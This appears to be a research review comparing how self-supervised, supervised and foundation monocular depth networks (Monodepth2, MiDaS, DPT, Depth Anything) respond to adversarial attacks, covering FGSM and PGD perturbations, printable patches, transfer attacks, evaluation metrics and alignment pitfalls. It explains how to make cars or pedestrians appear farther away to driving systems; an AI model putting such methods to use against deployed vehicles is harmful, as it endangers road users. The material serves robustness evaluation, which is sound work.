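# Adversarial vulnerability of self-supervised, supervised and foundation depth networks compared

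## Three ways to train a depth network, and how each is attacked

Monocular depth estimation predicts the distance of the scene at every pixel of a single image. Robots, driver-assistance systems and augmented-reality software use it because one camera is cheaper and simpler than a stereo pair or a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Nearly all current methods use neural networks, which are known to make large errors when their input is changed slightly and deliberately, in what researchers call an adversarial attack. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, multiplied the predicted distance of chosen cars and people by three to four, for instance from 20 metres to 80, with changes meant to be invisible to a person.

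A self-supervised depth network learns by reconstructing one video frame, or one image of a stereo pair, from another, so it needs no depth labels. A supervised depth network learns to match measured depth, usually from a lidar or depth camera, on one or a few datasets. A foundation depth model is a large network trained on many datasets and meant to work on new scenes without retraining. The three groups also tend to differ in architecture and size, so a gap in vulnerability between two of them could be due to training, architecture or size.

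### Why one image is not enough

A photograph records the direction of every point it shows but not the distance. Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014) pointed out in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* that infinitely many scenes could therefore have produced any given image. A network can still do well because most of those scenes are physically implausible, but the overall scale stays uncertain. A room and a good dollhouse give the same picture, and even in datasets without dollhouses, rooms and furniture vary in size. Eigen and colleagues measured the effect of this uncertainty by replacing the average log depth of each prediction with the true average. Their network's root mean square error in log depth fell from 0.28 to 0.22, so about a fifth of the error came from the overall scale.

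To get further, a network has to use pictorial cues. As distance increases, parallel lines converge, objects of known size look smaller, and objects standing on flat ground touch it higher in the picture. The last two cues each give a formula for distance $Z$. With focal length $f$, an object of true height $H$ and image height $h$ lies at $Z = fH/h$. If the camera is at height $Y$ above flat ground and the object touches the ground $y$ pixels below the horizon, $Z = fY/y$.

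In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested whether MonoDepth uses an object's size or its vertical position in the image to estimate distance. MonoDepth is a self-supervised network that learns from stereo pairs in KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car with cameras and a lidar. They cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into others, changing the size, the vertical position, or both. When they changed both, the estimates were close to correct. When they changed only the position, the network slightly overestimated the distance and its estimates scattered more. When they changed only the size, its distance estimates did not change.

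Other manipulations helped identify the cue the network used. Removing the middle of a car hardly changed the depth map, and the bottom and side edges alone were enough to produce an almost complete car. Without the bottom edge, the car appeared as two thin, separate objects. A fridge pasted onto the road did not appear in the depth map until the experimenters drew a dark shadow beneath it. False colours raised the mean relative error only from 0.124 to 0.128, but replacing textures with flat colours raised it to between 0.19 and 0.24.

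This result comes from one network on one dataset, as van Dijk and de Croon stress, and their edits were plainly visible, unlike most attacks. Still, it suggests why depth networks might be easy targets. If a few rows of pixels around the tyres largely determine the estimated distance of a whole car, an attacker needs to change very little of the image.

### Training on video

*Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2018) introduced Monodepth2, the standard example of self-supervised depth training. Monodepth2 uses two networks. The depth network takes one frame $I_t$ and outputs a depth map $D_t$. The pose network takes a pair of neighbouring frames and outputs the camera's rotation and translation between them. To predict the target frame $I_t$ from a neighbouring frame $I_{t'}$, the method places each pixel of $I_t$ in space at its predicted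 depth, moves it by the predicted camera motion, projects it into $I_{t'}$, and copies the colour found there. This gives a synthetic version of the target frame, $I_{t' \to t}$, which should look like the real one if depth and motion are right.

The photometric error measures how far it does not:

$$pe(I_a, I_b) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(I_a, I_b)\bigr) + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert I_a - I_b \rVert_1, \qquad \alpha = 0.85$$

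Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows and equals 1 when the images are identical. The other term, the L1 distance, is the absolute difference in pixel values.

Godard and colleagues added two corrections. A point visible in the target frame may be hidden in the previous or next frame, so at each pixel they kept only the smaller of the errors against those two frames. They also dropped pixels that already matched the neighbouring frame without warping, which usually happens when the camera is stationary, a car is moving at the camera's speed or a surface has no texture. These pixels would otherwise produce holes of infinite depth.

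Many wrong depths reconstruct a blank wall perfectly well, so the recipe also needs a smoothness term:

$$L_s = \sum_{k \in \{x,\,y\}} \exp\bigl(-\lvert \partial_k I_t \rvert\bigr)\,\lvert \partial_k d^*_t \rvert$$

Here $d^*_t$ is the inverse depth divided by its mean, and the sum adds up its horizontal and vertical changes. The exponential factor shrinks where the image has an edge, so a jump in depth adds less to the loss there. The total loss is $L = \mu L_p + \lambda L_s$, where $L_p$ is the photometric error, $\mu$ is the mask of retained pixels and $\lambda = 0.001$.

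Training on video alone cannot determine the overall scale, because doubling all depths and all camera movements gives the same reconstruction. A stereo pair with a known distance between its cameras does determine it. Moving objects remain a problem because the warping assumes a static scene. *Towards Robust Driving Perception* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same photometric error, value of $\alpha$ and two corrections, and adds a second training stage for moving traffic.

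### Training on measured depth

Supervised training is more direct. The network predicts a depth map and the loss compares it with the sensor's readings. Plain absolute or squared differences work, but because so much of the error is overall scale, Eigen and colleagues designed a loss that gives scale less weight. With $d_i = \log y_i - \log y_i^*$ the log difference between predicted and true depth at pixel $i$, and $n$ pixels in all,

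$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2 - \frac{\lambda}{n^2}\Bigl(\sum_i d_i\Bigr)^2$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary squared error in log depth. At $\lambda = 1$ the loss does not depend on overall scale. If a prediction is 10 percent too far at every pixel, $d_i$ is the same everywhere, the two terms cancel and the loss is zero. Eigen and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$, which halves the penalty for that uniform error but leaves enough for the network to learn distances in metres.

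Sensor readings have gaps. Depth cameras fail near object boundaries, on windows and on shiny surfaces, and the lidar in KITTI covers only the lower part of the image with scattered points. Researchers usually compute the loss only over pixels that have a reading, so the network's output for the sky is largely unsupervised.

Supervised networks of this kind are accurate mainly on images similar to their training data. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, that a network trained on the indoor dataset NYU Depth v2 fails on KITTI's street scenes, and vice versa, because the two datasets differ in scene scale and camera focal length.

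### Training on everything

The obvious cure was to mix datasets, but their labels do not agree. A laser scanner gives metres. Reconstruction from tourist photographs gives depth up to an unknown scale, and a 3D film gives disparity (a quantity proportional to inverse depth) with an unknown scale and an unknown offset. Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation*, solved this with a network now known as MiDaS. It outputs disparity, and its loss removes scale and shift from both the prediction and the label before comparing them. For a disparity map $\mathbf{d}$ with $M$ valid pixels,

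$$t(\mathbf{d}) = \mathrm{median}(\mathbf{d}), \qquad s(\mathbf{d}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} |d_i - t(\mathbf{d})|, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{d}} = \frac{\mathbf{d} - t(\mathbf{d})}{s(\mathbf{d})}$$

The loss is then the absolute difference between the two normalized maps. One version leaves out the largest 20 percent of the differences in each image, on the reasoning that they probably reflect bad labels. A further term compares depth gradients at four resolutions to keep edges sharp. The output is affine-invariant, meaning correct only up to an unknown scale and shift, so it does not give depth in metres. MiDaS was trained on five datasets, including frames from 3D films, and tested only on datasets that were not used in training.

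The early versions of MiDaS had convolutional encoders, which turn the image into features by building them up from small neighbourhoods. *Vision Transformers for Dense Prediction* (Ranftl, Bochkovskiy and Koltun, 2021) replaced this encoder with a transformer and called the result DPT, for dense prediction transformer. DPT-Large cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a vector, or token. The tokens then pass through 24 layers of self-attention, in which every token can draw on every other across the image. The head, which turns features into depth, takes the tokens from layers 5, 12, 18 and 24, arranges them by image position into four grids of different resolution, and merges the grids step by step with convolutions. DPT was trained with the MiDaS type of loss on ten datasets, about 1.4 million images, and improved on the best convolutional network by up to 28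 percent.

Readers cannot tell which architecture was attacked from the name "MiDaS" or "DPT" alone; they also need the version. DPT-Hybrid, a smaller variant, runs the image through a convolutional ResNet-50 before its transformer layers, and the later release *MiDaS v3.1* (2023) offers both convolutional and transformer encoders.

*Depth Anything* (2024), the first version, kept the DPT head but changed the encoder and the data. It starts from DINOv2, a general image encoder that learned its features from images without labels. Its developers trained a teacher network on 1.5 million labelled images, used it to label another 62 million, and trained a student on both sets. The unlabelled images helped only once the student had to reproduce the teacher's output on distorted input. The distortions were shifted colours, blur, and a rectangle of one image pasted into another. An extra loss term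 kept the student's features close to those of the original DINOv2. Training on these distortions looks a little like robustness training, but the distortions are random and an attacker searches for the worst case, so there is no particular reason to expect protection from one to carry over to the other.

*Depth Anything V2* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) dropped real labels altogether, because depth sensors misread glass and blur thin structures. Its teacher model uses the largest DINOv2 encoder and was trained only on 595,000 synthetic images, whose depth is exact. The teacher then labelled 62 million real photographs, and the student models learned from those labels alone. Yang and colleagues tried four families of pretrained encoder on synthetic data, and only the largest DINOv2 gave satisfactory depth on real images. The V2 models range from 25 million to 1.3 billion parameters, compared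 with 11 million in Monodepth2's encoder. Like MiDaS, they output affine-invariant disparity.

The current release, *Depth Anything 3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), accepts any number of views of a scene. It keeps a plain DINOv2 encoder and adds a second branch to the DPT head to predict the direction of the camera ray at each pixel. A separate single-image version predicts depth, whereas Version 2 predicts disparity. Version 2 is still in use, and the benchmark *Which Depth Estimator for Jetson AGX Orin?* (October 2026) tested both releases. Depth Anything 3 is no longer the most accurate network. *Depth Pro 2* (November 2026) reports an average rank of 3.6 for the best version of Depth Pro 2 and 8.2 for a Depth Anything 3 model, where lower is better.

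### Where the three kinds overlap

Two senses of "self-supervised" are easy to confuse. Self-supervised pretraining produces a general encoder such as DINOv2, which knows nothing of depth until someone trains a head on it. Self-supervised depth training is the warping procedure of Monodepth2. Depth Anything has the pretraining without the depth training: its depth comes from labels, whether measured, synthetic or written by a teacher. Monodepth2 is the mirror image, since its encoder starts from weights trained to classify the labelled photographs of ImageNet. (Attacks on DINOv2 itself are a further matter, and concern every depth network built on it.)

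The training signal doesn't dictate the architecture either. In *Transformers in Unsupervised Structure-from-Motion*, Chawla, Varma and colleagues (2023) used Monodepth2's losses to train a transformer encoder with a DPT-style head on video. Its mean relative error on KITTI was 0.112, against 0.111 for the convolutional version. MonoViT is another self-supervised depth network with a transformer encoder. Conversely, Ranftl and colleagues fine-tuned DPT-Hybrid on KITTI's measured depth, which makes that copy a supervised network apart from its initial training.

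| Network | What its depth training uses | Encoder | Where the encoder starts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | Video or stereo reconstruction | ResNet-18, convolutional | ImageNet | Depth, without known scale if trained on video only |
| Chawla and colleagues' network | Video reconstruction | DeiT or PVT, transformers | ImageNet | Depth without known scale |
| Eigen and colleagues' network | Depth camera or lidar | Convolutional | ImageNet | Log depth in metres |
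| DPT-Large | Ten labelled datasets | ViT-Large, transformer | ImageNet | Disparity up to scale and shift |
| Depth Anything V2 | 62 million teacher-labelled images | DINOv2, transformer | Pretraining without labels | Disparity up to scale and shift |
| Depth Anything 3, single-image version | Teacher-labelled images | DINOv2, transformer | Pretraining without labels | Depth up to scale and shift |

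Comparing the first row with the fifth changes every column at once. The first two rows come much closer to a controlled comparison.

### How an attack works

After training, the pose network and all the losses above are no longer used. Each depth network is a function $f$ from an image $x$ to a map of depth or disparity, so an attacker can treat them all alike. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attack is one made without this access. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, typically a few steps on the scale from 0 to 255, so that a person sees no difference.

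The simplest white-box method is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It picks a loss $L$ that measures how far the output is from some reference map $r$, computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the image, and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(f(x), r)\bigr)$$

One step assumes that the network responds in a straight line, and it does not. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\eta$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

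$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\bigl\{x_k + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{x_k} L(f(x_k), r)\bigr)\bigr\}$$

The "projection" in projected gradient descent (PGD) is the clipping step, which sets any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. Zhang and colleagues used this update under the name iterative FGSM and started from the unchanged image, whereas PGD normally starts from a random point within the budget. They also tried a variant with momentum, which accumulates gradients over the steps to keep the search from stalling at a poor local maximum. They attacked four convolutional networks trained on KITTI's lidar depth and, in the worst case, raised the root mean square error about tenfold.

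Zhang and colleagues used the true depth as the reference $r$. An attacker on the road does not have the true depth, but the network's own output on the unaltered image, $f(x)$, works just as well, because the aim is to move the output away from where it would have been. This output also covers every pixel, while true depth in the KITTI data that Zhang and colleagues used covers about 30 percent of them. It is already in the network's own units, so the attack does not need alignment (fitting a scale, or a scale and shift, before comparing the output with true depth).

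At the starting image, the output equals the reference, so the squared difference and its gradient are both zero, and FGSM returns the image unchanged. PGD avoids this by starting from a randomly perturbed image.

Moving the output is not quite the same as making it wrong, since a poor prediction could by luck move towards the truth. The triangle inequality limits how much luck can do. Measured over the same pixels and in the same units,

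$$\mathrm{RMSE}(f(x^{\mathrm{adv}}), y) \;\geq\; \mathrm{RMSE}(f(x^{\mathrm{adv}}), f(x)) - \mathrm{RMSE}(f(x), y)$$

where $y$ is the true depth. If a network's clean error is 4 metres and an attack shifts its output by 20, the error after the attack is at least 16. For an accurate network and a strong attack the choice of reference hardly matters. For a weak attack on an inaccurate network it can.

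A targeted attack minimizes the loss instead of maximizing it, using a reference the attacker has made up. Zhang and colleagues set the chosen car or pedestrian to 100 metres and left the rest of the map at its true values, so that only the object appeared farther away. To create this effect, the attacker must raise the output of the single-image Depth Anything 3 but lower that of Depth Anything V2, which outputs disparity, because disparity falls as distance grows.

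The output format also affects how much a given disturbance changes the predicted depth. Monodepth2's last layer outputs a number $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, which the network converts to depth using $D = 1/(a\sigma + b)$, with $a = 9.99$ and $b = 0.01$ to keep depth between 0.1 and 100 units. The same small change in $\sigma$ therefore shifts distant points more than near ones. Lowering $\sigma$ by 0.001 moves a point from 10 units to about 11, but a point at 50 units to nearly 100. The limit of 100 also caps how far away an attack can make a point appear, a cap that a network with unbounded output lacks.

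The attacks above are computed for one image at a time. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes once, over many training images, and then adds to any image. This is useful when the attacker cannot run an optimization on every frame from a moving car's camera. A universal perturbation is usually weaker than one computed for a single image, because the same pattern has to work on every scene. Zhang and colleagues strengthened theirs by computing it against a depth network and a segmentation network (which labels each pixel by the type of object it shows) at the same time.

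Perturbations spread over the whole image assume access to the camera's data. An adversarial patch does not. It is an optimized pattern confined to a limited region, and within that region its pixels may take any printable value:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

with $p$ the pattern and $m$ a mask equal to 1 where it lies. The limit is on area instead of on pixel change. To make a patch work as a physical print, an attacker optimizes it over many images, positions, sizes and lighting conditions at once.

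An attacker without the weights can either query the network repeatedly and infer from its outputs which changes to the input help, or compute the attack on a different network, the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. The second method is called transfer. Developers have published the weights of Monodepth2, MiDaS, DPT and most of the Depth Anything models, so white-box access is a realistic assumption for a product that runs one of these unchanged. Transfer becomes important when a manufacturer has trained its own network or fine-tuned a public one on private data.

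## What it means for one depth network to be more vulnerable than another

Researchers have measured the harm from an attack in at least four ways: the error of the depth map predicted from the attacked image, the increase in error over the clean image, the difference between the attacked and clean predictions, and the fraction of an object whose depth changed. These measures can rank the same two networks differently. Most are computed after alignment, a fitting step that can also change the ranking.

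### Error, rise and shift

Three standard metrics compare a prediction with true depth. With $d_i$ the predicted and $y_i$ the true depth at pixel $i$, and $n$ pixels that have a true reading,

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (d_i - y_i)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|d_i - y_i|}{y_i}$$

and threshold accuracy, $\delta_1$, is the share of pixels where $\max(d_i/y_i,\; y_i/d_i) < 1.25$. Far points dominate RMSE, since an error of 10 percent is 1 metre at 10 metres and 8 metres at 80. AbsRel gives both the same weight. Threshold accuracy ignores how wrong a wrong pixel is, so a car that moves from 20 metres to 30 costs as much as one that moves to 80.

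Suppose an attack raises the AbsRel of network A from 0.06 to 0.30 and that of network B from 0.12 to 0.34. B has the larger error under attack, but A has the larger rise (0.24 against 0.22), and A's error grew fivefold while B's nearly tripled. Someone choosing a network to install in a car should probably look at the error under attack, but studying how a training method affects a network's sensitivity requires the rise or the shift.

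The rise in error can also mislead. If a network predicts every distance 10 percent too short and an attack increases all its predictions by 10 percent, AbsRel falls from 0.10 to 0.01, even though the attack changed the depth at every pixel. For image classifiers, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, distinguish the average rise in loss, which they call "damage", from the probability that an attack can change the output, which they call "vulnerability". Lost accuracy never exceeds vulnerability, because a correct output has to change to become wrong, while a switch from one wrong class to another changes the output without lowering accuracy.

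Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, make a similar distinction for depth. Let $\Delta$ be an error metric such as AbsRel, $x_0$ the prediction for the original scene, and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the predictions for altered versions of it. Accuracy instability is the variance of the error against true depth over all the versions. Self-inconsistency leaves the true depth out:

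$$\kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta(x_i, x_0)^2$$

A perfectly self-consistent network also has perfectly stable accuracy, as long as the alterations leave the true depth unchanged. A network with stable accuracy may still be inconsistent, because two quite different depth maps can have the same error. Nugent and colleagues did not compute self-inconsistency for networks with affine-invariant output, because the error metrics depend on the scale and shift of the clean prediction, and there is no obvious way to choose that scale and shift without the true depth.

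For attacks on a single object, Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Beware of Road Markings*, introduced the mean relative shift ratio, MRSR, to compare eight networks whose outputs had very different scales. They paired it with the affected-region ratio, ARR, from earlier patch research. With $O$ the object's pixels, $f(x)$ the clean output and $f(\hat{x})$ the attacked one,

$$\mathrm{MRSR} = \frac{\sum_{i \in O} \bigl(f(\hat{x})_i - f(x)_i\bigr)}{\sum_{i \in O} f(x)_i}, \qquad \mathrm{ARR} = \frac{\bigl|\{i \in O : f(\hat{x})_i > 1.14\, f(x)_i\}\bigr|}{|O|}$$

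A positive MRSR means the object looks farther away. If the output is proportional to depth, an object 12 metres away with an MRSR of 1.5 appears to be 30 metres away. The two measures complement each other because a modest MRSR can come from a small shift of the whole car or a large shift of one door. MRSR is also signed, so pixels that move nearer cancel pixels that move away.

### How far a small budget can move an output

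Let $g(x)$ be one number computed from the network's output, such as the average distance of a car. For a small change $v$ to the image, $g(x+v) \approx g(x) + \nabla g(x) \cdot v$. Within a budget of $\epsilon$, the attacker's best change is then a single FGSM step on $g$, which gives

$$\max_{|v_j| \le \epsilon} \; g(x+v) - g(x) \;\approx\; \epsilon \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j}\right| = \epsilon\, \lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert_1$$

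The sum is the L1 norm of the gradient. An image of 640 by 192 pixels has 368,640 colour values. If each value shifts the predicted distance to the car by a hundredth of a millimetre per grey level, an attack that can change every value by up to 4 levels can shift the prediction by nearly 15 metres. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically shift it by about 2 centimetres. A network can therefore be stable under camera noise but easy to attack.

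The gradient depends on the units of the output, so a network that outputs centimetres would seem a hundred times as vulnerable as one that outputs metres. Taking $g$ as the logarithm of depth removes this problem. It also means depth and disparity networks can be compared directly, because $\log(1/Z) = -\log Z$ and the two gradients differ only in sign.

In experiments on classifiers, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that this first-order term accounted for most of the damage. They also proved, for a wide class of networks at initialization, that the L1 norm grows with the square root of the number of inputs, almost regardless of architecture. The growth persisted after training, though strong regularization reduced it. If the rule carried over to depth networks, running one on seven times as many pixels would make it about 2.6 times as sensitive. This is a guess, because the theorem concerns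 a separate network for each image size, whereas a model like Depth Anything V2 uses the same weights at many sizes.

Training length is another possible confounder. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training past the point where the training loss reached its minimum could improve test accuracy but made the network much less robust. Two networks with the same architecture might therefore differ in vulnerability only because one was trained longer.

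### Three worked examples

The first example is MRSR on raw outputs, where dividing by the clean output removes an unknown scale but not an unknown shift. Suppose a network's output at a car rises from 1.0 to 2.5 under attack, giving an MRSR of 1.5. A second network produces the same output plus 4 everywhere, so its value rises from 5.0 to 6.5 and its MRSR is 0.3. If both outputs are affine-invariant depth, the two networks are equivalent, because scale-and-shift alignment removes the 4. If 14 is added instead, the output rises by 10 percent, from 15.0 to 16.5, and ARR drops from 1 to 0.

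Fitting each network's output to true depth on the clean image resolves this. If the best fit for the first network is depth $= 8f + 4$, the best fit for the second must be depth $= 8f - 28$. When each fit is kept fixed for the attacked image, both networks' depth estimates for the car change from 12 metres to 24, and both have an MRSR of 1.0.

Even with no offset, the ratio also depends on whether a network outputs depth or disparity. If an attack makes a car at 10 metres appear to be at 25, MRSR is +1.5 in depth. In disparity, the same attack changes the output from 0.10 to 0.04, so MRSR is −0.6, and it can never go below −1 however far away the car appears. Averaging raw MRSR over both kinds of network therefore makes little sense.

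In the second example, an attack multiplies every predicted depth by 1.1. Per-image median scaling, the usual alignment for self-supervised networks, multiplies the prediction by the ratio of the true median to the predicted median. The attack also multiplies the predicted median by 1.1, so the scaling cancels it exactly and the measured error does not change. For a metric network, which outputs metres and needs no alignment, the same attack causes a 10 percent error, or 5 metres at a depth of 50 metres. Such an attack is realistic. In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020) rescaled whole scenes by almost exactly 10 percent. They chose the stereo-trained Monodepth2 because its output is in metres.

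Some benchmarks would miss an attack on scale even when the network is metric. In their survey of depth estimation, Liu and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to the output of every network, including those designed to predict absolute depth. This is a reasonable way to compare the shape of the depth maps alone, but it removes errors in scale. According to *What the Averages Hide* (2026), metric networks fail mostly on scale when given ordinary images, so an attacker has good reason to target it.

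In the third example, converting disparity to depth magnifies changes at far points, as in Monodepth2's last layer. A drop of 0.01 in disparity moves a point from 10 metres to 11.1, and one from 50 metres to 100. In general, a drop of $u$ takes $Z$ to $Z/(1 - uZ)$. For $u = 0.01$, this is infinite at 100 metres and negative beyond, so evaluation code has to impose a limit. The procedure in *MoGe-2* (2025) truncates the aligned disparity at the inverse of a maximum depth before inverting it. Like Monodepth2's built-in limit, that maximum limits the measured error an attack can cause. If the maximum is 80 metres, a point at 50 metres can be predicted at most 30 metres too far, so all the networks in a comparison need the same maximum.

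### Alignment as a source of error

Least squares, the most common way to fit scale and shift, is sensitive to outliers, and a successful patch creates outliers. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed the effect in *BenchDepth* with artificial data. They disturbed one corner of a perfect 500-by-500 depth map, making the corner smaller and the disturbance stronger at each step so that the total disturbance stayed about the same. Without alignment, threshold accuracy rose as the corner shrank, as it should when fewer pixels are wrong. With alignment, the trend was entirely different because the few extreme values distorted the fit for the whole map. Discarding outliers with RANSAC, which looks for a fit most points agree on, only partly fixed the problem. A patch on one car could therefore make the depth estimates for the rest of the street look inaccurate too.

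Fits that adjust only scale also differ in whether they spread an attack's error to other pixels. *What the Averages Hide* compares five such fits, including the median of the per-pixel ratios of true to predicted depth and the average of the logarithms of those ratios. If an attack triples the depth of a tenth of the pixels in a perfect prediction, the median ratio stays at 1 and the error stays confined to those pixels. Fitting with the log average shrinks the whole map by about 10 percent, which adds an error at every other pixel.

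The fit must also be made in the right space, because an unknown shift in disparity is not a shift in depth and a fit in the wrong space cannot remove it. *SpatialArena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored the same predictions under several alignments. Fitting Lotus-D, a disparity network, in depth nearly tripled its AbsRel. For two other models, one of them from the Depth Anything 3 family, ordinary least squares gave an AbsRel 55 to 59 percent higher than a robust fit did. These differences arose without an attack but are as large as those some attacks produce.

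Researchers have not agreed on a remedy. *The Fourth Monocular Depth Estimation Challenge* (2025) accepted every type of output, converted disparity to depth, and then fitted a scale and shift by least squares. This order works if only the scale of the disparity is unknown, but an unknown offset must be corrected before the conversion. *ReDepth Anything* (2025) reports results after fitting first in disparity and then again in depth. Dropping the second fit improved the scores on one dataset and worsened them on two. Chen and colleagues fit each network's output in its own space, using a loss that grows only linearly for large residuals. They choose the pixels using only the true depth, and a network fails the test if it outputs an invalid number at any of them. Under attack, this last rule prevents a network from improving its score by producing values that the evaluation would otherwise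 discard.

Even when the fit is good, a fixed depth map can score well on street scenes because they resemble each other so much. In *A Straight Line Is Not a Camera Pose* (2026), the average layout of other KITTI drives, fitted to each test image by scale and shift, had an AbsRel of 0.204 and a threshold accuracy of 0.675, both better than MiDaS's 0.236 and 0.630. The layout never uses the image, so no attack can affect it, and it is perfectly robust by any measure of how much an attack changes the output. An attack that replaced MiDaS's output with this layout would delete every car and still improve the score. MiDaS does extract something from the image, since a network that fills in sparse depth readings improved by about 3 percent on average when Li and colleagues supplied it with MiDaS's depth maps. But aligned whole-image error is a poor way to detect missing cars, which is a strong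 reason to measure the attacked object separately.

*Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* (2025) adds that people readily notice the distortion caused by scaling and shifting depth, while aligned metrics do not measure it. Li and colleagues would avoid alignment and judge depth maps by how much they help in other tasks, such as stereo matching or tracking a camera's position. The equivalent for attacks would be to measure whether a car that relies on the depth map still brakes.

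### Different rules for different kinds of network

Researchers usually evaluate self-supervised networks and foundation models on KITTI under different rules. Zhu and colleagues describe both sets of rules and score their own self-supervised network, FlexDepth, under each. For self-supervised networks the custom is median scaling against raw lidar:

$$\hat{D}_i = D_i \cdot \frac{\mathrm{median}(D^{\mathrm{gt}})}{\mathrm{median}(D)}$$

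For foundation models it is a least-squares fit in disparity,

$$\frac{1}{\hat{D}_i} = s \cdot \mathrm{disp}_i + t, \qquad (s, t) = \arg\min_{s,t} \sum_j \Bigl(s \cdot \mathrm{disp}_j + t - \frac{1}{D_j^{\mathrm{gt}}}\Bigr)^2$$

against a denser ground truth that combines five consecutive frames with stereo. The denser version handles moving objects better and exists for 652 of the 697 test images. The largest FlexDepth network scores as follows, with identical weights throughout.

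| Alignment | True depth | AbsRel | RMSE (metres) | Threshold accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median scaling | Raw lidar | 0.093 | 4.11 | 0.910 |
| Least squares in disparity | Raw lidar | 0.088 | 4.29 | 0.907 |
| Median scaling | Denser | 0.068 | 3.14 | 0.949 |
| Least squares in disparity | Denser | 0.063 | 3.19 | 0.952 |

Changing both the ground truth and the alignment lowers AbsRel by a third, with most of the drop coming from the ground truth. Zhu and colleagues attribute the effect of alignment to the extra degree of freedom, which they say inherently lowers the error. Here, alignment lowers AbsRel but slightly raises RMSE, probably because a fit in disparity gives most weight to near points, while far points dominate RMSE.

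These differences can reverse a ranking. FlexDepth's error of 0.093 under its usual rules looks worse than the 0.074 that Depth Anything V2's developers published for their large model. When both are scored under the same rules, FlexDepth's error is 0.063 and the large model's, as run by Zhu and colleagues, is 0.070. However, of the two, only FlexDepth had trained on KITTI video. In an attack study, mismatched rules would distort both the clean error and the rise in error under attack.

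Input size also affects the comparison. Reducing the input from 1722 by 518 pixels to 644 by 196 raised the AbsRel error of the small Depth Anything V2 model from 0.077 to 0.110. Shrinking every image to suit Monodepth2 would therefore make the foundation model less accurate before any attack, while keeping the larger size would give the attacker seven times as many pixels to change.

### When a weak attack looks like a robust network

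An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst error possible within the perturbation budget. A low error under attack can mean either that the network is robust or that the attack's search was poor.

Studies differ widely in how many steps they let an attack run. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) attacked a DINOv2 encoder with a depth head using 10 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. Wong and colleagues used 500 steps, which took about 12 seconds per image. In the road-marking experiments, Liu and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps against MiDaS and DPT but 500 against the other six networks. The tasks differ, and 10 steps may be plenty just to spoil a depth map. But unequal limits within one study make it harder to compare kinds of network, unless every attack had stopped improving before its limit.

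An unsuitable loss also weakens an attack. Wong and colleagues tried a method from image segmentation that pushes the output both away from the original prediction and towards the target. In segmentation the first push helps the second, since lowering the probability of one class raises the others. Depth has no such trade-off, so the push away from the original prediction overshot the target, and at equal budgets the error relative to the target was consistently higher than with a loss that only approached the target. An attack can also appear weak because its loss and the evaluation use different units. If it maximizes squared error in disparity, it uses its budget on near points and will look weak when evaluated by RMSE in metres.

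Obscured gradients are harder to notice. If the code clips depth at 80 metres before computing the loss, pixels beyond the limit have zero gradient and the search cannot bring them back within it. Rounding inside the network or its preprocessing has the same effect. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues, who used an approximate gradient to break the leading defences that relied on obscured gradients. A quick check is to try an attack computed on a different network. If it beats the white-box attack, the white-box search has failed, since the white-box attacker could have submitted the same image.

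### Conditions of a fair comparison

A claim that one kind of depth network is more vulnerable than another needs most of the following.

- Test images that none of the networks trained on. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found strikingly different gradients on training and test images, and Chen and colleagues dropped two datasets from their ranking because several models had trained on them. KITTI's test images are new to Monodepth2, but the camera and the kind of street are not.
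- One budget, applied to the camera image before each network resizes it. Where networks need different input sizes, at least one of them should run at both.
- The same goal for every attack, stated in depth. "Increase the car's log depth" is a goal that works for any output once the code has converted it. "Increase the output" is not, since it brings the car closer in a disparity network.
- A common stopping rule. Each search should continue until more steps and new random starts no longer help, even if some networks then need more steps than others.
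- Scale and shift fitted robustly on the clean image, in the network's own output space, and then kept for the attacked image. A second score with a fresh fit is worth reporting beside it. In the example of the 10 percent rescaling, the first score would show 10 percent and the second zero, and the gap is the part of the damage that a car could undo if it had another way to measure scale on every frame.
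- The same true depth and maximum depth throughout.
- Clean error next to error under attack, for the object and for the whole image, at several budgets. One network may hold up better at 2 grey levels and worse at 8.
- For any claim about the cause, networks that differ in one respect only. To blame the training signal, a study has to keep the encoder, its size, its starting weights and preferably the training images the same.

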